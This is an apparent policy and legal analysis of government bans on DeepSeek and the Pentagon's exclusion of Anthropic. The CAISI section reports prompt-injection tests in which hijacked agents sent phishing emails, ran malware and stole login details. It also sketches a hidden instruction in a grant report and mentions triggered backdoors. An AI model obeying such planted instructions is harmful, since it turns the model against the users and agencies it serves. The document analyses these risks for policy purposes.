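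A device ban guards against a different danger, that officials will hand over information themselves. Australian ministers evidently trust an American company under American law with that information more than a Chinese one under Chinese law. They may be right to, given that the United States is Australia's main ally, but this is a judgement about countries, and more careful testing of DeepSeek's models would not change it.

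A ban on OpenAI would have made more sense as a punishment. The government could have suspended the company's products until it explained the month's delay and showed that its monitoring worked. This would have given OpenAI a reason to hurry and other developers a reason to report their own incidents sooner, though it would also have hurt officials who already relied on ChatGPT.

Instead Australia chose rules for every developer, backed by fines and possibly criminal law, so its one response to a model's dangerous behaviour involved no exclusion. The rules will also take longer than Foster's direction against DeepSeek, which took effect the night she issued it. In September ministers hoped to introduce bills before the end of 2026 and pass them early the next year, and by December Information Age was describing AI safety legislation as something for 2027.

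### The first three US states

Greg Abbott of Texas was the first US governor to ban DeepSeek from government-issued devices. He called it "data-harvesting AI" and said Texas had to protect employees from Chinese espionage if they handled critical infrastructure, intellectual property or personal information. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York followed on 10 February 2025, and Virginia became the third state on 11 February, according to Inside Government Contracts' *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

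The three state bans differ in what they cover. Hochul banned only DeepSeek's app, from devices and networks that the state manages, and Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, issued an executive order that also covered only DeepSeek. Abbott banned DeepSeek along with several other Chinese apps, including the social networks RedNote and Lemon8. He has since expanded the list, adding Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and other Chinese technology companies in January 2026.

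Texas thus has something like Australia's deny list, except that Abbott describes its purpose as keeping out the Chinese Communist Party. Publishing a good safety framework would not change the fact that a developer is based in Hangzhou, and the growing number of Chinese companies on the list suggests that such a developer may be added whatever it does.

Hochul's reasons were somewhat broader than Abbott's. She cited censorship as well as surveillance by a foreign government. If censorship were the main worry, a ban on the app would be too narrow, because a copy of DeepSeek's weights on a server in Albany could give the same slanted answers. Testing the model's answers would make more sense.

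All three governors acted by order, which is fast, but a successor can withdraw an order just as quickly. The Texas legislature had already used a slower method, a statute, against TikTok. The 2023 law requires state agencies, local governments and public universities to keep the app off their devices. To get such a ban lifted, a company would have to persuade a majority of legislators that it had changed, and they might not meet again for a year or more.

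### Precaution and Beijing's objection

None of these governments appears to have published evidence that Chinese authorities had obtained official data through DeepSeek. Much of the public evidence of security problems came from private security companies. NowSecure found that DeepSeek's iPhone app sent some sensitive data without encryption and stored passwords insecurely. Wiz found a publicly accessible DeepSeek database that it said contained chat histories and secret keys, and DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it. These findings show careless engineering by a young company, which is a good reason to keep confidential documents away from it, but they don't show that the Chinese state was reading anyone's chats.

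CyberCX, an Australian security firm, went further, judging it "almost certain" that DeepSeek, its models and its users' data were subject to direction and control by the Chinese government. This claim concerns what Beijing could do, and Foster's direction likewise rests on exposure to foreign orders rather than on any known order.

The governments reply that they don't need a proven incident to act. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that the government "will not hesitate to act when our agencies identify a national security risk", according to Information Age's *DeepSeek ban extended to federal govt devices*. The case for this is strong for official devices. The Australian government can't get a document back once it is on a server in China, and may never learn whether anyone has read it. An agency loses very little by comparison if it gives up one free chatbot, because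 plenty of others do the same work.

The argument weakens as the exclusion causes more disruption. Removing an app from a defence official's phone is less disruptive than removing it from a small firm's whole office. A government should therefore have better evidence to stop contractors or the public from using a model than to ban it from its own phones.

China's foreign ministry accused Australia of politicising "economic, trade and technological issues". It also denied that Beijing had ever made companies or individuals gather or keep data illegally, or ever would. Even if true, the denial does not address Foster's concern about demands that might be legal in China but conflict with Australian law.

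The charge of politicisation is more serious, because it concerns whether Australia applies its standard evenly. Burke said the government's approach was "country-agnostic", but the three public entries on the deny list are a Chinese AI developer, a Chinese-founded social network and a Russian security company. Home Affairs treated an American supplier differently in February 2026. Its direction on vulnerable Cisco networking systems required agencies to find the systems, update them and check for signs of intrusion, but did not require them to remove the systems.

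Burke's claim is still partly defensible despite this comparison. DeepSeek cannot change Chinese law the way Cisco could fix a flaw in its software, and a rule about exposure to hostile governments will naturally affect companies from hostile countries. The objection applies better to Taiwan and Texas, where officials explicitly cited Chinese origin as a reason for the ban. But Taiwan at least has unusually good reason to be suspicious, because the government that might obtain its data also claims its territory.

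DeepSeek has no equivalent of Cisco's update. The South Australian, Victorian and Western Australian texts set no end date and no steps for the company to get off the list. The exemptions, like the Huawei waivers, help only the customer. DeepSeek could try moving its servers out of China, or even its ownership, as TikTok's American business did, but the governments of Australia, Taiwan and Texas have given no assurance that this would be enough.

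## The US federal orders against DeepSeek

In early 2025, American federal agencies began keeping DeepSeek off their staff's devices, much as Taiwan and the Australian states did. About eighteen months later, the federal government added a formal exclusion that covers purchasing as well as devices. The law behind the exclusion requires officials to notify the company and let it respond; none of the device bans required this.

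### From agency memos to an act of Congress

In late January 2025, the US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek for work or privately. On 28 January the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the Pentagon's networks, began blocking access to it, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. NASA and the Commerce Department also barred DeepSeek from government devices. Each agency decided for itself, so officials' access to DeepSeek at work depended on their agency.

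That February, members of both parties in Congress proposed a common rule for executive agencies, the No DeepSeek on Government Devices bill. The Senate version would give the White House budget office 60 days after enactment to write standards for removing DeepSeek, according to Congress Docket's summary, *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill.

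The bill's definition resembles the one in the TikTok act. It covers the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded DeepSeek, or from a company High-Flyer owns. An American firm's product built on DeepSeek's open weights would probably fall outside that definition. Naming High-Flyer could also weaken the ban if DeepSeek's ownership changes, since the TikTok ban lapsed once ByteDance had sold most of the American business.

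In December 2025 Congress passed the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which prohibits DeepSeek in intelligence systems. The act gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write the first standards, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. The section makes exceptions for national security purposes and for research, provided that agencies limit the risks. Civilian agencies still had no common rule.

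### How a FASCSA order is made

The 2018 supply chain act, FASCSA, let the government write such a rule without a new law for each company. The process starts with the Federal Acquisition Security Council, made up of officials from several agencies.

1. Someone refers a supplier or product to the council. The referral can come from outside the government, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), so a security researcher or even a competitor could start a case.
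2. The council reviews public and non-public information for *supply chain risk*, the danger that a supplier or other actor could sabotage, subvert or spy through a product the government uses.
3. If the council finds enough risk, it recommends that agencies stop buying the source's products, remove them, or both. It does not publish the recommendation but must notify the source, which then has 30 days to respond unless it gets an extension.
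4. Three officials decide separately whether to act on the recommendation. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for defence systems and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence systems. Each can adopt the recommendation, change it or decline it, as Mondaq explains.
5. The government publishes any order that results, and contractors must check whether it affects their work.
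6. The source has 60 days from notice of the order to appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

This gives a developer more warning than DeepSeek had in Italy, where the regulator banned its data processing two days after first writing to it. The act also lets the council describe, where practicable, steps by the source that might lead the council to withdraw its recommendation. That could work like the Korean privacy commission's list of corrections. But the council doesn't have to offer any steps, and the officials can act as soon as the response period ends, even if the response was good.

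The secrecy also makes it hard to tell how much bargaining goes on, including whether DeepSeek answered the council or the council told DeepSeek what changes might help. The Pentagon can also exclude a supplier without the council, using separate powers that became important in its dispute with Anthropic.

### Acronis, the first public order

The government published its first FASCSA order in September 2025, almost seven years after Congress passed the act. It excluded Acronis, the Swiss data protection company, from intelligence agencies' purchases and required the removal of its products from those agencies' systems. The order had taken effect on 11 July and has no end date, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025).

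The Director of National Intelligence posted the order on 15 September on SAM.gov, the government's website for contractors. By 18 September the General Services Administration had removed Acronis products from its online store for federal buyers, although the order covered only intelligence work. A supplier can therefore lose other government customers because of a narrow exclusion.

The public entry gives almost no explanation. Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain* reports that its stated basis is information the government had sent Acronis in a notice. Acronis may know what it did wrong, if anything, but other suppliers can't learn from the entry what to avoid. An outsider penalty would need a public explanation, because developers can only change their behaviour to avoid a penalty if they know what leads to it.

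### Homeland Security's order of July 2026

Homeland Security Secretary Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 against DeepSeek on 24 July 2026. The order became public on 19 October, and the Federal Register published it the next day. CyberScoop dates the order to 26 June, but EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) reports that the printed cover gives 24 July as the original release date.

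The order applies to civilian agencies, except for their national security systems and the separate systems that hold some of the most sensitive intelligence. Agencies immediately had to exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from purchasing, including from lists of approved products and online marketplaces, where an official might otherwise buy a tool without a formal tender. They also had to remove DeepSeek's products, and other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", or seek an exception.

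Mullin's reasons mostly concerned data on Chinese servers. He warned that information sent there "could produce actionable intelligence", alone or combined with public data. An official who asks the chatbot to tidy a meeting agenda reveals very little, but several hundred agendas might show which officials are working on a sanctions case and when they expect to finish. This is a good argument against using the hosted service, but not against running the model's weights on an isolated server.

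Agencies could ask for an exemption, a waiver of certain duties or more time. According to ExecutiveGov, they had to name the product, explain why they needed the exception and describe how they would otherwise reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, decides on these requests.

Requests for exceptions were due 60 days after the order was issued. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the published notice does not explain how to count those days. Counting from 24 July, the deadline passed on 22 September, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register. A contractor that had built a tool on DeepSeek might not have known to ask its agency for an exception in time.

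Even government researchers may need an exception. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested DeepSeek's models on its own machines, is part of the Commerce Department, a civilian agency. Unlike the law on intelligence systems, the order doesn't appear to contain a general exception for research, so CAISI would presumably need CISA's permission to keep DeepSeek's weights for testing.

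The Homeland Security secretary must review the order within a year and annually after that. This gives DeepSeek a regular opportunity to argue that circumstances have changed. Huawei has no such opportunity under Section 889. The secretary could presumably rescind the order without Congress, but the order doesn't appear to set any conditions for lifting it. Moving some servers out of China might not satisfy officials who also distrust the models.

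### The Pentagon and intelligence orders

The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders against DeepSeek under the same act. The table compares the three orders and is based mainly on an account by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

| | Homeland Security | Pentagon | National Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose purchases and systems | Civilian agencies', apart from their most sensitive systems | The defence department's | The intelligence agencies' |
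| Place of publication | Federal Register | Spreadsheet on SAM.gov | Spreadsheet on SAM.gov |
| Published reasons | Data, foreign access and technical flaws | None | None |
| DeepSeek's own products | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Other companies' products developed using DeepSeek | Covered expressly | Not covered expressly | Not covered expressly |

Oddly, the broadest order protects civilian systems, while agencies with more dangerous secrets have narrower ones. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies may have other rules that make broad wording unnecessary. Their contractors also usually face stricter checks before they can install software.

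The difference may be smaller in practice. The standard contract clause bars contractors from supplying or using products "produced or provided by a source" under an applicable order, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. If a contractor's program contains an unmodified copy of R1, a Pentagon official could reasonably argue that R1 is still DeepSeek's product, whatever name is on the program. The civilian order matters more when the contractor has altered the model so much that it is hard to still call it DeepSeek's.

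### A contractor whose tool never contacts China

Suppose a US firm sells a civilian agency a tool that reads grant recipients' final reports and flags missing receipts. The firm downloaded the weights of DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, trained the model further on old grant files and installed it on a server inside the agency. The tool has never exchanged data with DeepSeek.

The firm first has to check its contract for the standard clause, FAR 52.204-30, or the newer clause, 52.240-91. According to Legal 500, if either is present, the duties apply and the firm must make a reasonable inquiry into any DeepSeek products, or products built on them, that it has supplied to the government or used to perform the contract.

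The inquiry extends to subcontractors. The Ohio firm may pay another company to turn scanned receipts into text, and DeepSeek publishes an open-weight model for that task. The firm would have to ask which AI models its subcontractor uses, and perhaps which ones the subcontractor's suppliers use. It should also ask whether its own staff have used DeepSeek to write code for the tool or draft progress reports for the agency.

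The firm has three business days from discovering R1 to report it. If an engineer identifies R1 in the tool on a Thursday, the report is due the following Tuesday, unless there is a public holiday. The firm must also plan how to deal with the problem, which here probably means training a different model on the grant files and checking that it catches missing receipts as reliably as R1.

The agency, meanwhile, must remove the tool immediately, but replacing products built on a Chinese model can take months, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The agency might have to go back to checking receipts by hand for a while, though it could ask CISA whether a late exception is possible.

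The US order applies even if the tool never contacts China. South Australia and Victoria, by contrast, exempt models that run locally if the agency takes precautions and can inspect the codebase. The US order is easier to enforce because nobody has to decide whether a particular server is isolated enough, but it also rules out some tools whose main risk Australian officials thought they could manage.

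### What counts as "developed using DeepSeek implementations"

The phrase clearly covers the Ohio firm's tool, because the firm built it on R1, a DeepSeek model, and further training or a new name doesn't change that. The phrase is much less clear for products with a more distant connection to DeepSeek.

One such case is *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Suppose an American university trains a model partly on answers from R1, and a contractor builds a product on the university's model. The product contains none of DeepSeek's weights, but the university used a running copy of R1 to develop the model beneath it. An official could reasonably read the phrase either way.

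A contractor might also write an ordinary spreadsheet program with help from a coding assistant that runs on DeepSeek. The program contains no AI model and can't give a biased answer, but the contractor developed it using DeepSeek. By contrast, a company that reads DeepSeek's research papers and trains its own model by similar methods has probably used an idea rather than an implementation.

The lawyers' summaries don't settle these cases. In one passage, the alert that Legal 500 republished describes the order as covering products "created using DeepSeek", omitting the word "implementations". A contractor who relied on that summary might remove products that the order was not meant to cover.

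The word "use" in the contract clause is vague. After the Acronis order, National Law Review warned that contractors could only speculate about what counted as prohibited use. An employee who asks DeepSeek to improve a report for the agency has probably used it in performing the contract, while one who asks it to plan the office party probably hasn't.

The phrase is therefore clear enough for the products that matter most, which contain DeepSeek's weights or a modified version of them. Homeland Security could make it easier to apply by stating that it covers these products and addressing distilled models separately. Until then, cautious contractors will probably avoid anything associated with DeepSeek, and some less careful ones may not check their products thoroughly.

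Even a contractor who understands the rule may not be able to trace the model. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into another product without disclosing where it came from. A subcontractor may not know that the document assistant it bought was built on R1, so the reporting duty depends on every company in the chain keeping good records.

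### What CAISI measured

According to the House Homeland Security Committee's November 2026 report, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, has identified a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, as the open-weight model most capable of cyber operations released so far. The Homeland Security order does not name Zhipu.

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, a May 2025 update of R1, and the later V3.1) with four American models on 19 benchmarks. It found that the DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost and security, according to MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds* (2025).

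CAISI also tested whether attackers could hijack an agent by planting malicious instructions in the material it read during a task. Agents based on the updated R1 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on the American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

This result is more relevant to the Ohio firm's tool than where DeepSeek keeps its servers. A dishonest grant recipient could hide an instruction in a report for the tool to mark every receipt as present, and isolating the server wouldn't stop the model from reading it. The damage would be limited because the tool only flags receipts and can't email anyone or install software. An agent with access to the agency's payment system would be much more dangerous.

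CAISI also tested for political bias and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. This would matter if an official asked a model for a briefing on Taiwan, but probably not for routine tasks such as checking receipts.

The comparison warrants some caution. The evaluation followed a directive in President Trump's AI Action Plan, and its announcement included the boast that "American AI dominates". CAISI's finding on cost also fits poorly with the House committee's later report that low prices were one reason American companies were adopting Chinese models. Still, the gap in the security tests is large, and other researchers can download the same weights and run similar tests.

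CAISI's results don't show that China hid anything in the models. In an August 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary published by Senator Young's office (2025), legislators asked the department to look for *backdoors*, hidden weaknesses that someone can exploit later. A model that follows a stranger's instructions may just have had poor safety training. Ordinary tests might also miss a well-made backdoor, because the model would behave normally until the right trigger appeared.

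It is unclear whether Mullin relied on CAISI's results. According to Bot Mutiny, the order's footnotes cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House select committee report and NowSecure's analysis of the iPhone app, among other sources. MeriTalk reports that the department also warned of harmful and biased output, which CAISI had measured. If he did rely on CAISI's results, he was using data almost ten months old, and DeepSeek could have fixed some of the problems in newer models.

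Officials could use CAISI's tests to reward safer behaviour, because the tests measure something a developer can improve. Homeland Security could have offered to reconsider the weights if a new DeepSeek model resisted hijacking about as well as American ones, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

### The blacklist entry that was not published

The government held off on adding DeepSeek to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which could have hurt the company more by restricting exports of American goods and technology to it. An interagency committee approved the listing in 2025, but the department had still not published it in June 2026, according to a Reuters report reproduced in OODA Loop's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*. Sources told Reuters that the administration was trying to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

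More than 100 other companies were waiting, including the memory chip maker CXMT. MEXC's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) reports that the department had not updated the list since the previous October, its longest pause in over a decade. It is unclear whether the department has published DeepSeek's entry since.

The July order does DeepSeek little harm, because federal agencies were unlikely to become large customers and its model weights are free. An Entity List entry could do more harm by making it harder for the company to get the American technology it needs to train new models. Five weeks after the Reuters report, the administration was willing to protect its own systems from DeepSeek but had so far chosen not to add the company to the Entity List.

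This would weaken an outsider penalty aimed at Chinese developers, because a threat to exclude companies that ignore safety tests is less credible if officials drop it whenever they want something else from Beijing. A developer might reasonably wait for the next round of trade talks instead of paying for the tests.

Diplomacy might also explain why Homeland Security kept its order private until October, but the evidence is weak. The intelligence agencies left their order against Acronis unpublished for two months, and nobody attributes that delay to trade talks with Switzerland.

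### The September advisory on distillation

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American frontier models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to Bot Mutiny, the agencies said the companies had extracted "billions of tokens" (words or parts of words) since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

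Distillation can be legitimate, as when a developer trains a small, cheap model on the answers of its own larger one, but the agencies called these campaigns malicious. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where requests come from. This accusation, that the companies took capabilities from American developers, is separate from the complaint about officials' data.

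The advisory came out more than six weeks after the July order, so it can't have been a ground for the order, although American companies and officials had accused DeepSeek of distillation well before the order. Distillation also doesn't explain why the order singled out DeepSeek, since the agencies accused five other companies of it too. CyberScoop notes that DeepSeek is the only Chinese AI developer the order names.

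DeepSeek's early fame may partly explain why the council, which takes cases one supplier at a time, started with it. Its app was already on officials' phones in January 2025, several agencies had banned it by that spring, and Congress had investigated it. But Moonshot and Alibaba also publish open weights, so a contractor who removes R1 could replace it with another Chinese model and still comply with this order.

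### Congress's proposals since October

When Homeland Security published the order in October, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, praised it and promoted a much broader bill. His No Adversarial AI Act would ban all AI models from foreign adversaries on federal systems, according to the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The ban would stop the contractor from replacing R1 with Alibaba's Qwen.

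On 20 November Moolenaar's committee and the House Homeland Security Committee published a joint report on Chinese models in the wider American economy. They had spent seven months examining why companies use the models and requested documents from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that American businesses already used Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use was hard to track.

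The committees also described breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A federal purchasing rule would not have prevented this, even if it removed DeepSeek from every American agency, because criminals could still easily download the model's weights.

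Testing before release might help, but only if the developer would withhold the weights after bad results. The committees say that someone could remove the safeguards from Zhipu's open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A developer that had signed something like the Seoul commitments might have to keep such a model on its own servers or not release it at all.

Moolenaar's bill would give a Chinese developer no obvious reason to withhold a dangerous model. A company that did so would lose the users and influence that come with open weights, and its safer models would still be banned from federal systems because they came from China.

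## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop its last two limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic regarded both as safety limits and refused, and the Pentagon excluded the company. Anthropic could probably have avoided exclusion by signing a contract, whereas DeepSeek could do little about the main American complaint against it, that it is subject to Chinese law.

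### Two limits on Claude

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the uncontested facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Pentagon staff and contractors used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers with fewer restrictions than the commercial one.

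Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person's decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into any Pentagon contract to buy AI.

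Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, and that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, an analyst may lawfully read public posts one at a time, but a model could use the same posts to compile profiles of millions of people. If the law has fallen behind, a promise to obey it offers less protection than it seems to.

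The Pentagon's position was that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do, according to Lin's summary in the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

### The ultimatum and the posts of 27 February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency.

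He also said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. This threat is hard to reconcile with the first, since it implies that Anthropic is too valuable to lose rather than too dangerous to use.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump used Truth Social to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, would get six months to phase it out.

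A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", starting at once.

Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on USAi, its AI service for other agencies, the same day, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. That Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down an internal request to use Claude.

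The Pentagon prepared its formal justification after the announcement. Michael finished a four-page memo on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designations on 3 March. Anthropic received two letters the next day, each based on a different law. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Sections 3252 and 4713

Hegseth used the same phrase, "supply chain risk", in his letters, but Congress has defined it in two laws. Congress wrote the older law, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, after worrying in 2010 that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of FASCSA, the 2018 act that authorised the orders against DeepSeek, and lets an agency head exclude a supplier without waiting for the interagency council.

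The table draws on Lin's order for Section 3252 and, for Section 4713, mainly on National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
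| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command and weapons | Covered information technology products |
| What Hegseth had to find, or did find | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, and also that the risk is significant and the need to act urgent |
| Court that heard Anthropic's challenge | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
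| Result by November 2026 | Struck down | Upheld |

Both laws also impose procedures. Section 3252 requires the secretary to consult procurement officials and tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they were inadequate. The Pentagon's own regulations add a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Under Section 4713, Hegseth's finding of urgency let him exclude Anthropic first and hear its objections later. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, after it had sued.

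### What Hegseth announced and what the law allowed

A software firm might use Claude in two programs, one sold to the Air Force for scheduling aircraft repairs and one sold to hospitals for scheduling nurses. Hegseth's post would have forced such a firm to drop Anthropic entirely or give up its military work, a choice neither law allows the Pentagon to impose.

Section 3252 might not affect the firm. The Justice Department told Lin that the designation would apply only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular Pentagon project, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A contractor with an ordinary licence could use Claude to write code for a national security system, unless the Pentagon forbade it by other means.

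The exclusion under Section 4713 extends further into contractors' work. A firm that works for both the Air Force and hospitals must keep Claude out of its Air Force work but may still use it for the hospitals. If the firm's contract contains the FASCSA clauses, it may also have the same duties to inquire and report as contractors that used DeepSeek, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

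Section 889, the comparable rule against Huawei, took an act of Congress, but Hegseth announced his rule against Anthropic in a social media post. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the rule and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant it.

She declined, partly because the Pentagon has so much freedom in choosing contractors that it could enforce the post by quietly giving work to someone else. Hegseth had not withdrawn the post, and several law firms had already warned defence contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. Even an announcement with no legal basis can therefore isolate a company, because its customers have to guess what officials will do.

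### Why the California court found retaliation

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending Trump's directive, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to another supplier. On 27 August she made a final ruling for Anthropic on four of its five claims.

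Lin's main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The company had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the exclusion. Lin pointed to the timing, because the Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for two years while it cleared and praised the company, and the private negotiations had stayed polite. She found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until the dispute reached the press.

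The officials' statements also supported her view. Hegseth's post accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in a memo that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, but Lin found that it had not shown this. In her view, Michael was pursuing a deal by email while Hegseth was publicly making an example of the company, which suggests that the publicity led to the punishment more than the refusal did.

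Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit Section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. Michael had argued that restrictive terms would give the company an "operational veto", making it such a risk. Lin read "adversary" and "subvert" in the definition as referring to hidden attacks, which would not include a supplier openly stating its terms.

The procedure was also poor. Hegseth declared that no milder measure would work, but neither the record nor his letters to Congress identifies which ones he had considered. Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the risk assessment that the regulations assign to the under secretary for intelligence.

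He also made a serious technical mistake in the memo, claiming that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The company presented undisputed evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Each new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government then dropped this claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin ruled that the Pentagon had violated due process by not giving Anthropic a chance to respond beforehand, when the company could easily have corrected the mistake.

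Lin found that Anthropic had not shown that Trump had no power to issue such an order at all. Her ruling leaves room for a president to stop agencies from using a developer's products, provided that the order does not punish the company for speech and the company gets a fair hearing.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

Anthropic's FASCSA challenge went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). In April, a three-judge panel refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The panel weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering in military purchasing during a war, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*.

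On 25 September the panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Their reasoning depended on the word "manipulate", which they took to mean something like "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to decline certain tasks, whatever the company's intentions.

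The majority thought the Pentagon had grounds for concern. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority cited tasks Claude had refused to do for government users and a dispute over whether the contract barred the model from an overseas military operation. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" when needed.

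This reading of the statute makes only the supplier's motive irrelevant. The government's motive still mattered to the First Amendment claim, and the majority disagreed with Lin about that motive. It accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the exclusion harmed it, but found "no causal connection" between the two. It said the Pentagon had acted because the company refused an essential contract term. In their April order, the same judges had called a refusal by Anthropic the "impetus" for the determination (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

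The majority also excused the lack of an earlier hearing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that the majority cited the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute, and noted that Anthropic had since been able to respond without changing Hegseth's mind. The court's docket reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that Anthropic had received the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration by 4 June.

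Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She argued that Congress wrote the law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk "being designated a national security threat".

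### How both rulings can stand

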